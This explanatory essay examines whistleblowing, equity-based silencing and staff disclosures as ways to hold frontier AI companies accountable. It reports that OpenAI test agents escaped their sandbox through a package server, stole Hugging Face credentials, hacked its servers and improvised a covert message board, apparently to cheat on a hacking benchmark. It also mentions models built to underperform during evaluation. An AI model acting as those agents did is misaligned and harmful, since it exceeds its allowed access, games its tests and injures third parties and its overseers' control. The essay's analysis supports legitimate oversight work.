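# Whistleblowing, information and funding from AI company staff as a source of accountability

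## AI company staff, what they know and who can use it

Whistleblowing is when an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. In artificial intelligence, it mostly concerns frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff see test results, security failures and broken commitments that outsiders learn about late or never. Staff can take what they know to an accountability body, which is any outside body that can examine a company's conduct and bring about consequences for it, such as a regulator, a court or a newsroom. Some staff also give these bodies money.

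Apart from staff, outsiders have few ways to learn what happens inside AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It counted whistleblower protection among the main tools for getting information that developers do not volunteer.

Non-executive staff are the employees and contractors who do not set company policy: researchers, engineers, and people in policy, security and operations. The category is defined by power rather than pay. An executive who thinks a test is too dangerous can stop it. A board member can vote to replace the chief executive and can demand documents (Delaware law gives a corporation's directors a right to inspect its books). Companies also commonly agree to cover the legal costs of directors and officers who are sued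 over their work. A staff engineer usually has none of these powers or protections. Engineers can object, and if that fails, they can drop the matter or take it outside the company at their own legal expense, while the company controls their salary and often a good deal of unsold equity.

AI company staff see the work directly. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) observes that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. Their knowledge does not reliably reach people higher up in the company, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

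### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks AI agents (models that pursue a task by running code and using tools) to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. The agents could still install software packages through an in-house server that ran a product called Artifactory and was connected to the internet.

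OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August. From 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in the package server and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them pass. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined credentials like these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside the package server.

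No human directed any of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a plainer summary published the same day, called the episode a "warning shot" and attributed it largely to cheating. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. (OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July; *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, gives 16 July.) On 19 July, agent activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure set off one of the company's alarms. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials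 among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face the next day to have them revoked. OpenAI learned who the attacker was because Hugging Face had already revoked some of those credentials after its attacker took them.

OpenAI (2026) told the public about the incident on 21 July. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the matter two days later. But people inside OpenAI had known parts of the story since May.

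| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using a message board, and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents were scanning the research network and using the package server as a message board; the responders let the test continue | OpenAI |
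| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server | OpenAI |
| 16 July | The public | Autonomous AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | Willison |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| By 23 July | The White House | It was monitoring the incident | Revell |
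| 28 July | The public | Agents had also used accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests | OpenAI |
| 5 August | The public | Agents had first reached the internet in May | Willison |
| 26 August | The public | An OpenAI team had noticed at the time | OpenAI |

Eight weeks separate the first row from OpenAI's first public statement. The Hugging Face break-in had not yet happened in May, so it would be unfair to say OpenAI hid it for eight weeks. At that point the team had a warning, one of several that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They patched the server, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

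OpenAI's understanding of the break-in also changed as it investigated. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with updates from July to September, OpenAI wrote that it had first seen the break-in mainly as a security issue and later came to see it as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This change may explain some of the delay, but not all of it, since Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's report.

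Related incidents took longer to become public, and often someone other than the company revealed them. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held aggregate figures, and the Australian government said that no personal information had been accessed. Australians learned of it in September from their prime minister, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. On the same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

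Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. In November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the company had recently admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

### Four kinds of information

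An OpenAI staff member in those months could have given an outsider several things, and the law treats them very differently from one another.

The most familiar kind of information staff can disclose is evidence of a legal violation, such as records showing that a company concealed an incident it had to report under SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law. Whistleblower law was built around cases like this. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025, the most important protection for staff at these companies was a general California statute that covered only disclosures about law-breaking. The category is also narrower than one might expect. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state judged that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. So an engineer who brought records of the hack to the state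 in July would have been disclosing what OpenAI itself called "an unprecedented cyber incident", but not a breach of that reporting duty.

Staff may also have evidence of a danger that breaks no law. In a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold, a routine safety test shows that a company's new model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds protections that its employees think anyone could get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal. They also doubt that an employee fired for telling the government would have had any legal recourse under the law at the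 time. They attribute this to law lagging behind new technology. The file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, and by the time the courts had settled whether it was legal, successors using slightly different technology had replaced it.

The misdescribed test results in that hypothetical belong to a third kind, evidence that a public statement is false. California's lawsuit depends on such evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The people who ran the tests are well placed to confirm or refute these allegations. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out, which the staff on shift would know. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. According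 to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alarm went off a day before the two companies made the connection. A false statement can also violate the law, such as consumer protection law, so one document may be evidence of both.

The last kind is context that helps an outsider understand a published report. OpenAI reported, for example, that on 27 June on-call staff traced the suspicious scanning to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A reader cannot tell from this what those staff had been told about the events of May, whether a colleague disagreed, or what the consequences of halting the run would have been. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained no employee reasoning. Somebody who was there could supply this context in two paragraphs. But it might reveal no crime, new danger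 or lie, so it fits badly under whistleblower laws even if an evaluator or reporter needs it.

### Some legal vocabulary

A protected disclosure is one that the law forbids punishing someone for making. To qualify, the content, the recipient and the person making the disclosure must all meet the law's conditions. Even an honest and important disclosure can fail any of these conditions. For example, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was a bill before the US Congress in 2025. As Bullock and Arnold read it, the bill would protect an employee who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety to the appropriate government officials or inside the company. It would not protect the same report to a newspaper, or a report to the government about a highly speculative future harm.

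Whistleblower protection laws forbid retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, legal threats or other harm that an employer imposes because of a disclosure. The main difficulty is proving that the disclosure was the reason. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said that they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny.

Confidentiality is a duty not to reveal information, and most staff take it on by signing a non-disclosure agreement with their employer. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when the criticism rests on public facts. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an obvious example. The law protects trade secrets even if no one has signed an agreement.

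Much of what a worried employee wants to disclose, such as the fact that a test ran without proper monitoring, is confidential but of little use to a competitor. The same documents tend to contain technical secrets, though, and Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees pass such secrets to competitors.

### Who can use the information

Staff usually report first to the company itself, through an internal channel such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a board contact. Outside bodies that receive information differ mainly in whether they can compel a company to answer.

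Regulators and attorneys general can demand documents, sue, and seek fines and court orders. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November under a law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state said its subpoenas had produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. An investigator in that position does not know which documents exist, so an insider who can name the right one, or say who wrote it, may help more than another subpoena.

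Courts can also compel companies to act, but only once somebody brings a case. Each side can then demand the other's records and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a company to pay or change what it does. Lawsuits are slow, and a company can settle before the evidence becomes public.

Legislatures write the laws that others apply, and a committee of the US Congress can summon witnesses and subpoena papers. A single member has far less power to obtain information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, cites a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress who had asked about other incidents. All three writers openly support AI whistleblowers, and the piece presents their side.

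Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test models or review a company's risk management. They can assess raw technical evidence that most lawyers and reporters could not, and their critical findings are hard to dismiss. METR and Redwood Research, for example, investigated the behaviour of the Hugging Face agents and published their own report. Evaluators cannot force a company to open its files, so what they learn depends heavily on what the company agrees to show them and what its staff feel free to explain.

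Watchdog groups, mostly nonprofits that monitor the industry, have no power to compel companies to disclose information. They can publish, lobby and complain to regulators. They can also follow a subject for years, which lets them combine small pieces of information from many people.

Journalists reach the public fastest, and sometimes a journalist's question is enough to get a company to disclose something, as Google's disclosure showed. But they are also among the riskier people for an employee to talk to. The federal bill that Bullock and Arnold describe would have protected employees who reported certain kinds of danger to the government, but not those who took evidence of the same dangers to the press or a watchdog group.

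## The case for relying on insiders, and the objections

The case for relying on AI company staff is mostly about deterrence. A company that hides a problem needs everyone who knows about it to keep quiet. If there is a real chance that one of them will report it, the company may disclose the problem first. The argument has five steps, and each depends on an assumption that can be wrong.

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, including training records, test results and engineers' messages about them. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, outsiders mostly learn what developers choose to disclose. But sometimes the evidence does not exist, because developers themselves understand a new technology's risks poorly. If a test was never run, staff have no results to pass on, though they can still report that it was not run.

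Disclosure rules only partly fix this, because they rely on what companies choose, or are able, to report. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. SB 53 and similar laws now require more disclosure, but companies still write the reports themselves. The assumption is that companies sometimes have a reason to leave things out, and that a regulator reading the filing could not tell.

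An outside evaluator can check some of what a company reports, but sees only a particular version of a model, for a limited time, with whatever access the company grants. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier models, describes how a company could exploit this by getting one model approved and then using another, or by building a model that acts less capable than it is until someone enters a password. This limited view matters only if what evaluators miss differs from what they see. For chatbots that millions of people use, outsiders may miss little, since thousands of independent researchers are willing to look for flaws. The case for relying on insiders is much stronger for things the public can't access, such as unreleased models, internal tests and security.

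Staff see much of the rest. But this helps only if someone sees enough to recognise a problem, and large organisations divide knowledge among their staff. At OpenAI, the team that noticed the agents' message board in May and the leaders who handled the 5 July incident each knew only part of what had happened, and both might honestly have thought they had nothing worth reporting.

The last step is that a credible chance of staff reporting makes misreporting riskier. This holds only if the company believes that staff might talk, someone outside acts on what they say, and exposure would hurt the company more than hiding the problem helps it. The company must also respond by becoming more honest, when it could instead limit how many people know about the problem.

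### A simple model

Suppose n people know about a problem, and each reports it with probability q, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| People who know (n) | Chance that each reports (q) | Chance of at least one report | Loss from exposure that makes hiding the problem a bad bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | about 45% | more than 2.2 times the gain |
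| 30 | 4% | about 71% | more than 1.4 times the gain |
| 5 | 2% | about 10% | more than 10 times the gain |

The last column assumes that any report exposes the company and that the company simply compares its expected gains and losses.

Legal protection works by raising q. Each of the thirty people in the first row is very unlikely to report, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 45%, and doubling q raises it to 71%. Internal secrecy lowers n. If the company tells five people instead of thirty, each of the five would have to be about 11% likely to report to bring the chance back to 45%. So a company can undo much of the effect of legal protection by telling fewer people. Secrecy has a drawback, since people cannot fix a problem they have not heard of. Restricting access is also a normal way to protect model weights, so an outsider cannot treat it as a sign of guilt.

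The outcome also depends on what the recipient does. If a regulator follows up only half of the reports it receives, the effective reporting rate for the thirty people in the first row is 1%, and the chance that at least one report is followed up is about 26%.

The 2% is only an illustration, and real rates may be much lower. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar formula that also accounts for time to estimate how long a group can keep a secret before a member leaks it, on purpose or by accident. It bases its leak rates on three scandals: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study (in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis) and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The rates ranged from about 4 to 250 leaks per million people per year. At the lowest rate, more than 1,200 people could keep a secret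 for ten years with only a 5% chance of a leak.

These rates are low partly because Grimes wanted to be generous to conspirators and so counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 of the National Security Agency's staff. The FBI estimate uses 500 forensic staff, although only 28 were dedicated hair analysts, whose testimony was central to the scandal. Using 28 instead gives a rate of about 0.4% a year. On the other hand, all three secrets were exposed, which Grimes accepts may push the estimates up. Even at 0.4% a year, a person would take between four and five years to reach a 2% chance of reporting, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

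The formula's weakest assumption is that people decide independently whether to report. Colleagues have the same managers, hear the same rumours and often own the same shares. If nine times out of ten everyone is too frightened to report, and one time in ten people feel freer to speak and each reports with probability 20%, the average q is still 2%. But the chance of at least one report among thirty people drops from 45% to about 10%, roughly the same as for five people who decide independently.

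A single dismissal can frighten the rest of the staff. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. They argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such cases, and that the remaining staff take note. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have had a similar effect, whatever the reason for it. The fear is reasonable, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suffered retaliation.

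Shared loyalty can keep people quiet even when no one is afraid. Staff who believe their company is the most careful in the race may all conclude that a scandal would only help a less careful rival. A large group can also be less likely to speak up than a small one, if each person assumes that a colleague who is more senior or has less to lose will do it. This is a reason to protect people in different situations, such as contractors, former employees and engineers on work visas. They have different things to lose, so one may speak when the others will not.

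### Whistleblowers in plans for licensing and treaties

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has agreed that it is safe. US regulators approve aircraft and drugs this way. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposals in the US Congress, one of them still a discussion draft, that would create a regulator able to block dangerous AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring approval before any advanced model is released.

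*Certified Safe* examines how companies might evade approval regulation. Secret training on a large scale is fairly easy to detect because it needs huge data centres, but secret use of a model is much harder to detect. Right after a supervised training run, a company could copy the new model and have its own engineers use it without approval, and no customer would notice. The paper counts this among the deepest problems for approval regulation, and whistleblower protection is one of the few defences against it. It recommends federal protections and rewards for staff, partly because potential whistleblowers fear losing their equity.

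The proposal's main precedent is Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators noticed the discrepancy, and the company gave them a series of technical-sounding excuses. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee defied instructions from supervisors and told regulators about the devices. Under approval regulation, insiders would often play the same role, explaining anomalies that outsiders had already found. Their reports would also have a firmer legal footing than most AI disclosures do now. Ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of crimes and regulatory violations, which would include submitting false results or using an unapproved model once a law forbids them.

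Treaties are a harder case, because the government that should protect the whistleblower may be the one breaking the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways for states to check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three use hardware, such as security features in AI chips or sensors that measure a data centre's power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering, which all rely on "the difficulty of having large groups of people collude". States could set up whistleblower programmes quickly, while the hardware still needs years of development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

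A programme that can start quickly may still fail to catch anyone. Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are (n and q again). They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as data centre builders. But a government that meant to cheat could use a small, vetted team and keep it under surveillance. AI that does engineers' work would shrink the team further, a worry that has grown since they wrote.

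Their design for a whistleblower programme is meant to work despite that surveillance. The inspected side would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control, because encrypted email is little use to someone whose office has cameras and whose computer may be compromised. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a person with something to report would not stand out. Visitors would also check their employer's official declarations about their own work. This helps when knowledge is divided among staff, since an engineer may not know that a violation has taken place but can still see that a declaration is wrong.

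Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to research towards AI far smarter than humans. The treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent a report, and offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware, working on a different approach to AI, might escape notice.

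The draft is weak where it depends on the states it is meant to restrain. A credible report can lead to an inspection of a suspected site only if the treaty's executive council agrees by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so the draft seems to let either government block an inspection of its own sites. It also allows a researcher's home government to oversee interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct. Few people would accuse their government of cheating with one of its officials in the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* more sensibly calls for neutral settings and guarantees of safety.

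### Objections

Protection for whistleblowers might give cover to people who leak trade secrets or model weights, since an employee who can copy an incriminating document can often copy something more valuable. But most reports do not require revealing such secrets. An engineer can tell an investigator that a test failed, and where to find the record, without handing over any code. Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose, and would rule out copying models, data or code. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company loses little when the public learns what its competitors already know, and that more sensitive material can go to the government if the government keeps it safe.

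That last condition is hard to meet. *Certified Safe* recommends that a regulator limit which of its staff can access model weights, and impose a waiting period before they can join an AI company. Newsrooms and small nonprofits would struggle to match these precautions, so the reply works better for reports to government than for reports to the press.

Trade secrecy also does harm. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that courts have refused to let defendants examine the code of software that produced the evidence against them. Katyal sees whistleblower protection as one way to correct the imbalance between the companies that design such systems and everyone else. Christopher Wylie, for example, risked liability by breaking non-disclosure agreements to reveal how Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal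 inquiries followed.

Some information is dangerous no matter who owns it. For example, a report that a model can help someone build a biological weapon might include the instructions. Security researchers have long dealt with a milder version of this problem. Bommasani and colleagues recommend their solution, which is to describe the general risk publicly and give the details first to those who can fix the flaw. A whistleblower who says the company published a false test result needs to show only the published result and the real one, not the model's answers. An investigator may eventually need the answers too, and it is then very important that the investigator can be trusted with them.

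The objection that whistleblowing could make staff less candid inside the company is harder to dismiss. Engineers who think a colleague might report their remarks may write less down and argue less openly, and the company would then understand its own failures less well. But staff also hold back when they fear their managers, and managers may listen more carefully to an engineer who could go to a regulator. It is hard to say which effect is larger. A law that covers serious dangers and false statements, but not ordinary technical disagreement, would probably do the least damage, because colleagues could still argue about whether a test was any good without worrying about being reported. US aviation authorities collect reports of safety incidents confidentially to encourage people to speak frankly.

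Staff can also be wrong. An engineer may see an alarming log without knowing that another team has already fixed the fault, or may be acting on a grudge or for a political cause. By the same model, if each person at a company of 1,000 has a one in a thousand chance per year of sending a mistaken report, the chance of at least one such report in a year is 63%. Anything that makes true reports more likely will probably also increase the number of false ones.

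The answer is to treat a report as the start of an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when investigators can confirm an allegation independently. A whistleblower's motive matters less than it might seem, because it doesn't affect whether a document is genuine. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* reports that at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have at least partly moral motives. That is mildly reassuring, but those cases involved real wrongdoing, so they are weak evidence about people who report things that turn out to be harmless. An innocent company still has to answer questions, and publicity may harm it, so there is good reason to send uncertain reports to an investigator before a newspaper.

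Staff tend to think like their employer, and this is the objection that the replies answer least well. Employees chose to work there, many own shares that would lose value in a scandal, and those who disagree most strongly tend to leave. (Staff who fund outside watchdogs may have the same financial interest, which creates a separate conflict.) Staff can still deter misconduct, because one dissenter is enough and people who leave take their knowledge with them.

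Interviews also help, because an employee who would never volunteer a complaint may still be unwilling to lie when asked directly. Baker and colleagues think that staff who agree to lie may struggle to lie convincingly. But an interviewer has to know what to ask. If everyone at a company has come to see a risky practice as normal, nobody will think to mention it, and an outsider will have to find it in the records.

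## Confidentiality contracts, equity and the freedom to criticise

An employee who wants to talk about a problem may have signed a contract that forbids them to. The non-disclosure agreement that staff sign when they join normally still binds them after they leave, and some companies have also asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

A promise not to disparage the company prevents a former engineer from saying publicly that its published safety report is thin, even though a confidentiality agreement alone would allow her to say so.

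Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, points out that a company can define confidential information as everything that is not public. Under that definition, if managers said openly in meetings that they don't care whether a system treats people fairly, an employee could not repeat it outside, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Some agreements also forbid signers to mention that the agreement exists, so outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent because she is content or because she signed an agreement.

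### How equity enforces silence

A company that thinks a former employee has broken such a promise would normally have to sue. It would need to prove the breach in court and might lose, and the case would draw attention to the criticism. Equity can give the company a way to avoid suing. Staff at start-ups often get most of their pay as shares or share-like units, which they earn (or "vest") over several years. If the company's documents let it cancel vested units when someone refuses to sign or later speaks out, it can do so without going to court, and the former employee has to sue to get the units back.

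A company can also threaten critics less visibly, by controlling who may sell shares. Shares in a private company have no public market, so staff who want to sell mostly depend on tender offers, which are organised sales to buyers the company has approved. If the company decides who may take part, it can prevent a critic from selling for years and still truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's equity. This power weakens once the company lists its shares on a stock exchange, and it disappears for people who have already sold everything.

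### The OpenAI exit papers

OpenAI used both threats. In its separation letter, it told departing staff with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but this one also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI and a promise not to reveal the agreement. In return, signers received only the equity they had already earned.

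Vox obtained the documents and some related correspondence. In two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and instead said he would be ineligible for future tender offers.

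Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the equity provision dated from 2019. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by outsiders who compiled a partial list of former staff, estimated that over 500 people may have signed. Several people on the list later took senior jobs at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, which tests models. Readers of their work could not tell whether these former staff were free to criticise OpenAI.

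The arrangement came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. On 11 May he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had turned the agreement down, and that the equity was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

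He had put most of his family's wealth at risk to keep the option of criticising OpenAI later, though he wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still under the confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

Piper (2024) made the terms public on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, according to AIWI. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

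On 22 May Vox published documents that made this hard to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's staff equity. The papers allowed that company to reduce the vested units of anyone OpenAI dismissed to zero, and to choose who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon had signed the separation letter. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. But Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) cites exit papers that OpenAI's chief operating officer signed as late as 29 April. OpenAI seems to have kept using the terms after some of its staff knew they were wrong.

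On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024), the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kokotajlo kept his equity. His 60 days had probably not run out, which may be how OpenAI could say it had never cancelled anyone's units. Sayidali and colleagues observe that press coverage made the company back down and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

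### What the reversal left open

The release was less clear than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) collects the messages OpenAI sent to former staff. Some said that OpenAI was releasing them from the clause, but others said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, noted that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of OpenAI's email was unclear. Jeremy Schlatter was free to criticise the company, but he read his letter as still barring him from saying that the old agreement had existed, and he had to ask permission to tell people he had been released.

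Piper was nonetheless confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contracts widely. About half a dozen former employees she knew had all been released, and people who left before 2019 could get a release by asking. The exception for mutual agreements mattered more, because Piper thought it covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI to found the company. They are among the people best placed to judge how OpenAI is run.

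Former OpenAI staff gained better access to equity sales in June 2024. In earlier tender offers they could sell up to $2 million of equity, against $10 million for current staff, and OpenAI had excluded people who worked for competitors. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that OpenAI would now apply the same limit to everyone and let people who worked for competitors take part. OpenAI also gave up its power to force buybacks of units at "fair market value". That power had worried former staff because they had filed tax documents valuing their units at $0 when they received them.

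Current staff kept priority whenever staff wanted to sell more stock than investors would buy. In the next sale, in December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock, while about 400 current and former staff were entitled to sell $2 billion. According to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024), current staff were guaranteed sales of $10 million each, and former staff only $2 million. The same gap had previously applied to the maximum each group could sell. Favouring current staff is a normal business choice, and nothing suggests that OpenAI used it against critics. But former staff still depend on rules that the company sets and can change.

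In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees felt free enough to ask a federal judge to hear their view that the company was abandoning its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025). But Barnes doubts that non-disparagement clauses were ever the main obstacle to criticism. She thinks criticism was held back more by confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power over researchers (who may want to collaborate with them or have friends there) and researchers' wish to look neutral. If she is right, the 2024 reversal freed people to give opinions but released little of the information that outsiders lack.

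### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, who had filed a complaint about OpenAI's contracts, asked the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate. The complaint rests on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

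Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported the central allegations that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from contacting the SEC about violations and made them give up any reward for doing so. The whistleblowers also objected that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements were secret.

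OpenAI's earlier promise to change its contracts is not a complete defence. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over wording that predated the law behind the rule, even though KBR had agreed to correct it and tell staff. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements that stopped clients from volunteering information to the SEC.

The complaint has had more visible effect in Congress than at the SEC. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and for the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Under the rule, nobody should need permission to talk to the SEC. Five other senators also wrote. AIWI found no public sign that the SEC had acted. Even a successful case would have a narrow effect, because the rule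 protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations. To be covered, an engineer worried about a dangerous model would need evidence that the company had, for example, misled investors about it.

### Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. It said it would not enforce the old ones and that signers were free to discuss them, but that it would still honour mutual agreements.

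One critic replied to McCandlish that the secrecy of the clauses had been explicit, not a result of ambiguous drafting. *Neel Nanda's Shortform* partly supports this. Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, had signed a secret non-disparagement clause in exchange for cash. He later thought that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered declining the money. When he asked, Anthropic released him from the clause and from having to keep it secret.

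Paying for silence is fairer to employees than OpenAI's method, because anyone who refuses loses only the payment. But if the deal is secret, it is no better for the public, who still can't tell who has been paid.

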